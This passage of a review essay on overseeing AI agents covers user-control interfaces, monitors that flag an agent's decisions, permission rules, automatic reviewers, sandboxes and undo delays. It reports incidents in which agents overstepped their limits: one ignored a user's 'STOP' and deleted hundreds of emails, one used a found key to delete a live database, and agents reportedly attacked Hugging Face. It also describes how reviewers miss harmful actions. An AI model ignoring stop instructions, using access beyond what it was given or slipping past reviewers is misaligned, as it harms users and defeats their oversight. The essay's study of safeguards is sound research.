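*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes Pista, an experimental agent for Microsoft Excel that involves the user much more. The researchers designed it to pause whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause it shows the formula, the cells involved and an explanation. The user can ask a question or correct just that step. If a correction affects later steps, Pista creates a new branch and keeps the original, so the user can compare them. The researchers added branches after testing an earlier version with eight people. Five of them had hesitated to make corrections because they couldn't predict what else would change.

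Sixteen people then did one financial task with Pista and another with a plain agent, which made its changes directly and summarised them afterwards. With Pista, people felt significantly more in control and found the agent's changes easier to follow. They also gave fuller explanations of what the agent had done, averaging 4.4 relevant points compared with 2.9 with the plain agent. This seems to be a real gain in what Passi and Singh call knowledge.

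The evidence that users found more errors with Pista is much weaker. Sessions with Pista averaged 2.12 issues found, compared with 1.75 without it, or about six more across all 16 sessions. The paper doesn't report this difference as significant, and the count includes issues that Pista itself flagged. Either way, the finished spreadsheets met only about half of the requirements (53% with Pista and 50% with the plain agent).

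In interviews, several participants described problems they thought they would otherwise have missed. The paper's abstract contains a stronger claim, that users detected errors that a later review "would have failed to surface". This is plausible, since a bad formula is easier to see on its own than in a finished sheet, but participants can't easily know what they would have found with the other agent.

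One participant said that trusting Pista more meant they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Sabouri and colleagues mostly treat the extra trust as a benefit, and note that people who checked carefully also trusted the result more. But the results were barely more accurate, so the extra trust may not have been justified. The clickable list of requirements and assumptions in Magentic-UI raised the same worry, because it made people more confident in wrong answers.

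### Picking out the decisions that matter

Users can't check every step of a job that runs for hours. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, by Sun, Yan and colleagues, tests whether a second model can read the agent's work, pick out the decisions a user should verify, and cite the evidence for them. Their benchmark covers software engineering and has three parts of 100 examples each.

In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted several conditions from a project's written requirements. The model had to notice that the code was making choices the requirements no longer covered, such as how to score unanswered questions in a test. In SilentSwap, they left the requirements alone and changed five behaviours in the code in ways the existing tests didn't detect. The model had to find the changes. FeedbackTrace uses records of real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had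 decided. The model saw only the part of the record before the objection and had to identify the decision.

Eight models took the tests, each with the material in its original form and again with a version that grouped related evidence and linked it to its source. The scores run from 0 to 1, and the best were

- 0.56 for identifying the missing conditions in SpecGAP, a score that also penalises false findings;
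- 0.61 for locating the changed code in SilentSwap;
- 0.52 for identifying the decision in FeedbackTrace.

Grouping the evidence helped most of the models, but it barely changed the best FeedbackTrace score, which was already 0.51.

Real monitoring would be harder in one respect, because the models were told there was something to find. They were asked for exactly five changes in SilentSwap, and told in FeedbackTrace that every session contained a relevant decision. Sun and colleagues therefore ran a separate test on three of the models, in which half the examples contained nothing the user needed to know. The table gives the results for real coding sessions, with d′ calculated from the two rates.

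| Model | Record | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Original | 90% | 88% | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Grouped | 94% | 84% | 0.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Original | 50% | 40% | 0.3 |
| Kimi K3 | Grouped | 58% | 30% | 0.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Original | 46% | 36% | 0.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | Grouped | 54% | 16% | 1.1 |

Luna has by far the highest detection rate, but only because it flags nearly everything. A user who received its alerts would probably soon stop reading them. GLM-5.3 is best at separating sessions that need attention from those that don't, but it still misses 46% of those that do. Each rate comes from only 50 sessions, so small differences mean little. However, grouping the record improved d′ for all three models.

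Giving the models more of the record wouldn't have helped with the real sessions. When Sun and colleagues examined these three models' failures on FeedbackTrace, the relevant evidence was in the model's input every time. Similarly, people in the log experiments often read about a questionable step without seeing why it mattered.

FeedbackTrace also can't measure the most worrying cases, because it includes only decisions that a user eventually noticed and objected to. The benchmark measures models and doesn't test whether users who receive the alerts make better decisions.

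The paper comes closest to that in five demonstrations with OpenAI's Codex, each run once with the review system and once without. In one, Codex had to choose the best settings for a classifier, but the plan didn't say whether overall accuracy mattered more than finding every positive case. Without the review, Codex chose accuracy and explained its assumption afterwards. With the review, it asked first, and the user also chose accuracy. Letting the user make that choice matters for consent, even when there is no mistake to correct.

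In another demonstration, the review showed that some extra training data came from the examples used to score the model, so the apparent improvement couldn't be trusted. Codex kept the original settings instead of the higher-scoring ones. These are useful catches, but five chosen cases can't show how often the system would make them.

### Making people think first

An older idea is to make people think before they can accept the AI's suggestion, using designs that researchers call cognitive forcing functions. The best-known experiment, in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), predates today's chatbots and used a simulated AI. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement. The AI named the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

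Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people using the forcing designs. That is a large improvement, but people with no AI were right 49% of the time, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

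The forcing designs may have made people somewhat warier of the AI's good suggestions as well as its bad ones. Over all questions, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with the designs and 56% without them. If a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that success on the questions where the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. This calculation is rough because the published averages include statistical adjustments.

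These results combine all three forcing designs, which didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer first works better than a short delay. People rated the forcing designs as more complex. Those who trusted the AI most and most wanted to keep using it tended to do worst when it was wrong, so a company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction could easily pick one that leaves users worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

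Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment on AI-written plans, no set of questions worked reliably better than having none. Participants found questions about what would happen if a step failed more helpful than questions about the plan's assumptions, yet those who got the "what if" questions accepted flawed work most often. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested ways to stop people from leaving fraction problems to a language model, but its final test measured how well they did without the model, not whether they caught its mistakes.

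The results may be mixed partly because effort helps only when people can use it to check something. *AI Watchdog* also describes five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A question about an agent's assumptions makes users pause without making those assumptions easier to verify.

For our traveller, a forcing design might hide the hotel dates until the traveller has typed in the expected arrival date, then highlight any difference. This would take a few seconds and would catch an agent that had picked the wrong night. But a traveller who has forgotten that the flight leaves on 12 May and lands on the 13th would type the 12th, so the design would not flag a hotel booked from the 12th.

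### Changing warnings and comprehension checks

Security researchers have found that they can keep people's attention more easily by varying how a warning looks. In the app store experiment by Vance and colleagues, students whose warnings kept changing ended up refusing 21 percentage points more of the risky apps than the other students did. That gap is about as large as the gain from forcing designs in the meal experiment, and changing the appearance takes almost no effort from the user.

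But the students had an advantage over most users of agents, because they already knew which permissions to refuse and only had to notice them. A new colour or layout might make a traveller look at a payment prompt again, but they won't learn from it that a fare is non-refundable if the prompt leaves that out.

The quiz the students took beforehand was a comprehension check. Medical researchers use similar checks to find out whether patients understand what they are agreeing to, and can explain again if they don't. Such checks can teach people a good deal, but even after the telephone quizzes about how health plans pay doctors, most patients still had large gaps in their knowledge.

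For an agent, a short quiz would make most sense before the first use or before a major change in what the agent can do. It could cover whether the agent may spend money without asking again, or what happens to connected email accounts. A user who answered correctly would be closer to giving real consent, but might not stay attentive for long, since the students passed their quiz and still grew careless. If there were a quiz on each action, users could pass by copying answers from the screen. The traveller, asked when the hotel booking starts, could copy "12 May" and miss the mistake.

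### Which gains are real, and do they last?

The studies used different tasks and measures, so the redesigns can't be strictly ranked by comparing their figures. The results do show which redesigns changed what people caught and which mainly changed how the work felt.

| Redesign | Effect on catching errors | Other effects | Length of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled checks | Not measured | 13.54% less time; most users preferred them | One session |
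| Control over each step | 2.12 issues found instead of 1.75; not reported as significant | Better understanding, more sense of control | One session |
| A model that picks out decisions | Not tested on users | Many missed decisions and false alarms | No user study |
| Forcing designs, simulated AI | Right choice when the AI was wrong rose from 8% to 27% | Seemed more complex | One session |
| Questions about AI-written plans | No reliable improvement | Extra questions to answer | One session |
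| Warnings that change appearance | 76% of risky apps refused at the end instead of 55% | Little extra effort | Three weeks |

The best evidence of better detection therefore comes from studies of meal pictures and phone permissions, not of AI agents. Researchers have measured a benefit over weeks for only one of these redesigns, warnings that keep changing, which slowed the decline in users' attention but did not stop it.

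Single-session studies probably overstate how well the more demanding designs work. After a month of daily use, people may have learned which answer dismisses a question about assumptions. Forcing designs and quizzes are therefore most promising where prompts are rare. A traveller could reasonably type an arrival date once per trip, but a developer who had to do something similar fifty times a day would try to turn it off.

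## Which safeguards work without the user reading anything?

All of these redesigns still rely on the user's attention. A standing rule needs that attention only once, when the user chooses to allow a whole class of actions, forbid it, or be asked each time. Software then applies that choice to every such action, so a ban works just as well when the user is tired.

### Rules set in advance

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested standing rules on 113 Americans who didn't work in software. Each person supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, from sorting an inbox to getting to the airport. Eleven were necessary to do what the user had asked. The other seven were overreach, actions beyond the request such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

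One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model had already allowed eight actions and referred ten to the user. Before the day began, the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

| Design | People | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time |
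|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| Model refers some actions | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| User's own rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, people's own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between the rules and the model's referrals was less certain. Rules reduced the number of prompts, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time people spent setting the rules.

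Reckless rules weren't the main problem. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for only 10. Between them, the 35 people faced 245 overreach actions. Their "never" rules blocked 31, their "allow" rules let 15 run, and their "ask" rules sent 199 back to them, of which they approved 133. A person had therefore approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran. If these people had refused the returned actions as often as the first group did, they would have blocked

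(31 + 0.597 × 199) ÷ 245 ≈ 61%,

which is slightly more than the first group.

It isn't clear why they approved so much. Some of the people who most objected to an action had presumably chosen "never", which left a more relaxed group to answer the prompt. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rules group was less protected even counting the "never" rules. For reading private messages, ten "never" rules and six refusals protected 16 of 35 people (46%), compared with 22 of 34 (65%) in the first group. Perhaps people who had set rules felt they had already dealt with the danger, but Yan's experiment can't settle this. It also wasn't fully randomised, because late recruits all joined the rules group, though the result was similar without them.

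Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision, though it seems like a cautious compromise. In this experiment, 23 of 35 people chose "ask" for private information, although a "never" rule would have blocked two overreach actions and nothing the user needed. They couldn't have known that in advance, and "never" rules did block 11 necessary actions. A ban on all spending, for example, rules out paying for a ride to the airport. Yan suggests narrower rules, based on the recipient or the amount, but hasn't tested them.

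### Why did people refuse so much more than Anthropic's testers?

The people who approved each action refused about 60% of overreach, while Anthropic's 1,053 testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Yan's participants also wrongly refused about 6% of necessary actions, so their sensitivity was

d′ = z(0.596) − z(0.059) ≈ 0.24 + 1.56 = 1.8,

compared with the rough estimate of 0.8 for the testers. They were also readier to say no in general, and turned down about 27% of all requests.

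Plain wording probably explains much of the difference. Users can understand "Read your private messages" without technical knowledge, and they are the best judges of whether they asked for that. But a dangerous command can look much like a safe one to someone who doesn't stop to work out what it does.

The share of bad requests probably matters too. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study were overreach, so participants saw a dubious request at least every few minutes and had good reason to keep looking. Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a whole session.

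Fatigue from repeated prompts can't account for most of the gap, because the testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The type of participant doesn't explain it well either, at least if technical knowledge helps, because the people without software backgrounds did better. The two experiments differ in all these ways at once, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed. But in ordinary use, overreach should occur in far fewer than 39% of requests, and the 60% would probably fall with it.

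Some of the overreach that people approved may not have been a mistake. In the first group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action raises the group's refusal rate to 68%. Someone who reads "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip" and says yes has authorised the insurance, even though they never asked for it. Other approvals are harder to defend. People in the rules group were asked to approve 56 overreach actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

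### How automatic reviewers work

Claude Code's automatic reviewer checks only some of the agent's actions. In the version Anthropic described in early 2026, the agent could read files and edit those inside the project without review. For riskier actions, the reviewer saw the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent couldn't persuade it to make a bad decision. A fast first check leaned towards blocking, and a slower second check reconsidered whatever the first had flagged. The reviewer applied more than twenty rules, such as those against destroying data or weakening security, and considered whether the user had authorised the action.

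When the reviewer blocks something, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user decides.

OpenAI's Codex works inside a restricted area called a sandbox, and an automatic reviewer checks only the actions that would reach outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer route four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Without the reviewer, it would have asked the user 720 times.

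Whether a reviewer blocks an action or refers it to the user makes a big difference. The model in Yan's second group referred all seven overreach actions to users and only three of the eleven necessary ones, but users approved 46% of the overreach. If the model had blocked everything it flagged, none of the overreach would have run, but users would also have lost three actions they needed, including the airport ride.

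### Do automatic reviewers reduce harm?

Besides its experiment with testers, Anthropic studied real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to such analysis. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review.

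Users chose which kind of review to have, so this isn't a randomised test. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches to checking actions by hand when working on live systems. If many people do the same, sessions checked by hand contain more opportunities for serious harm, whoever is checking.

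The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If, for illustration, Anthropic's systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones, serious unrequested harm would affect at least 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all automatic ones, so the apparent advantage could disappear. Anthropic doesn't report the share it flagged or the number of sessions behind each figure. The comparison is consistent with the tester experiment, but it doesn't measure how much harm the reviewer prevented.

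Anthropic made automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans from 14 August, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), automatic review has been the default on every plan since version 2.1.283. Many users will now rarely see a permission prompt unless they change the setting.

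### What a reviewer can't know

Anthropic tested its earlier reviewer on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, and the reviewer missed about nine (17%). It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a developer who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't given it permission to overwrite the project's history.

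Reviewers can do much better when someone has written the permission down. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight review systems identical actions with different evidence of authorisation. For example, a refund might be allowed while an employee had authority to make it, but forbidden after a manager withdrew that authority. Two systems judged all 160 cases correctly, but another allowed 58 of the 80 forbidden actions.

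Adding reviewers doesn't easily fix such mistakes. On a harder set of real access rules, pairing the best reviewer with a second one prevented one wrong approval but blocked 171 requests that the rules permitted.

Most of our traveller's wishes aren't written down anywhere. Booking a hotel room for the wrong night costs less than $1,500, damages nothing and is the kind of thing the traveller asked for, so a reviewer looking for dangerous actions has little reason to stop it. A reviewer like Claude Code's also wouldn't see the airline's web page, which may be the only place the arrival date appears.

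A system could try to predict what each user wants. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people what data they would let an assistant share in various hypothetical situations. Their model predicted people's choices with 66.9% accuracy without data on their earlier decisions, 85.1% overall, and 94.4% on its most confident predictions. That could spare people many prompts, but about one prediction in seven was wrong. Even a correct prediction isn't consent in Faden and Beauchamp's sense, because the user hasn't authorised anything.

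Reviewers can also misjudge what an action will do. The same command might clear temporary files in one project and delete the source code in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command there, and shows a reviewer what changed. If the reviewer objects, Caper restores the snapshot. On 682 test tasks, harm occurred in 6.7% with Caper and in at least 14.8% with each of six other systems. But Caper can't reverse anything that leaves the workspace, so it cuts off internet access while the command runs, which means an agent can't use it to try out a hotel payment.

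### Limits the agent can't forget

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to delete or archive. She told it, "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting anyway. In the posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue explained that the method had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its working text and lost her instruction in the process.

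Yue was watching, understood what was happening and objected at once. She sent several messages over about three minutes, including "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on until she ran to the computer it was running on. By then, it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). More careful reading wouldn't have helped her, because nothing outside the model enforced her instructions to stop.

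If OpenClaw's connection to the inbox had allowed reading but not deleting, losing the instruction would have done no damage. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the action a model selects from the permission the system exercises. An enforced limit restricts the permission, so it holds even when the model has misinterpreted or lost the user's instructions.

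Our traveller could use several such limits. A payment card capped at $1,500 stops a $3,000 fare even if the traveller would have approved it. An agent without access to email can't search it for a passport number. Letting the agent draft a message to the hotel but not send it keeps it from sending something embarrassing, but the traveller then has to read the draft and may not read it carefully.

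Companies already combine limits with automatic review. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, forbid the most dangerous commands, and a manager at Garner Health has set the automatic reviewer not to approve messages to other people. These examples come from Anthropic's own customer stories, so they are better evidence that such arrangements are practical than that they prevent harm.

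How well limits work depends on where people set them. A spending cap doesn't stop the agent from booking the wrong night for $120, and a tight cap might stop it from booking anything. Limits also take effort to set up, and users often grant more access than a task needs, as with the earlier agent that could edit a whole workspace. No experiment described here measures how much spending caps or restricted access reduce the harm done by consumer agents. The argument for them is mainly that they can make some actions impossible, such as deleting email when the agent has no means of doing so.

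### Time to undo

Where a limit would get in the way too often, the next best protection is to make the action reversible. A coding agent showed the need for this in April 2026 when it deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent had been doing a routine task in a test environment. It found an access key on the user's machine that covered the whole account at Railway, the database's host, and used it to delete the data. *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (AI Incident Database, 2026) includes a report of a 30-hour crisis for PocketOS and its customers.

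Railway already gave anyone who deleted data through its website 48 hours to undo the deletion. But when the request came from a program, the deletion was immediate, Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* on Railway's blog. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs. It also promised to show customers more clearly how much access each key gives, since a narrower key would have kept the agent away from the live database.

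A delay like this helps people who read nothing beforehand, but only if somebody notices the damage in time. A company will easily notice that its database has vanished, but our traveller could have free cancellation until the day before arrival and not discover the wrong date until they reach the hotel desk. Undo therefore works best for mistakes with obvious effects, and it can't take back a private message that someone has already read.

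Yan proposes a short countdown before reversible actions, during which the user could cancel. This would interrupt people less than a prompt does, but it would let every unnoticed mistake through. It seems reasonable for moving an email to a folder and much less so for buying a non-refundable ticket. An ordinary program could catch some mistakes without the user's attention. For example, it could compare a flight's arrival date with the first night at the hotel and block the payment if they didn't match. The program would need reliable data, and Busch suggests requiring sellers to publish more detailed terms in a form that software can read.

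### People who read on the user's behalf

Disclosures often work because a regulator or campaign group reads what customers don't. For agents, an employer is the most obvious candidate to do this. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations give overseers time, training and relevant expertise, and decide in advance who can halt an agent, cancel its access or demand that it redo the work. An employee with time and these powers is much better placed to oversee an agent than one who is rushed and can only click "deny". Passi and Singh haven't compared organisations that follow this advice with organisations that don't. People who use an agent at home, for example to book a holiday, have nobody to oversee it for them.

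Outside auditors could help home users too, by examining how an agent behaves across thousands of tasks. A traveller who gets a wrong hotel date may put it down to bad luck, but an auditor who sees 500 such errors can recognise a defect. At an industry conference in March, the researcher Kate Crawford called for audits that trace a failure from end to end and establish who was responsible. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that she used the phrase quoted in the title to describe companies blaming the algorithm when something goes wrong.

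Auditors need access to the records, and in the US they have often depended on companies' goodwill for it. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face on their own initiative, OpenAI let outside researchers see information about the incident. Newton (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, describes this as voluntary and notes that OpenAI published more detail than it had to.

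Incident databases depend on someone making a failure public. The OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database recorded the Yue and PocketOS cases, which had both already attracted wide attention online. Small failures that users never notice, or are too embarrassed to post about, won't appear, so we can't use the databases to measure how common such failures are. Other companies can still learn about a weakness from them. Passi and Singh want organisations to report failures of method as well as security breaches, which would cover cases like the fruit-fly agent that reached an acceptable number in the wrong way.

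Liability could give companies a reason to act on what auditors and incident reports reveal. Companies that build agents, and the services those agents connect to, can add a spending cap or an undo period for all users at once, whereas each user can only try to be more careful. But if a recorded click on an approval prompt were enough to shift the loss to the user, the cheapest response for companies would be to add more prompts.

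Strict liability has drawbacks too. Companies might raise prices or remove useful features, and there is little direct evidence about its effect on agents. Railway changed its deletion rules within days, under public pressure and without a court order, but it was dealing with a spectacular failure and a customer who could prove what had happened. A traveller who loses $120 on an empty room is unlikely to sue. The agent's maker would pay for losses that small only if a bank or regulator gathered the complaints and forced it to.
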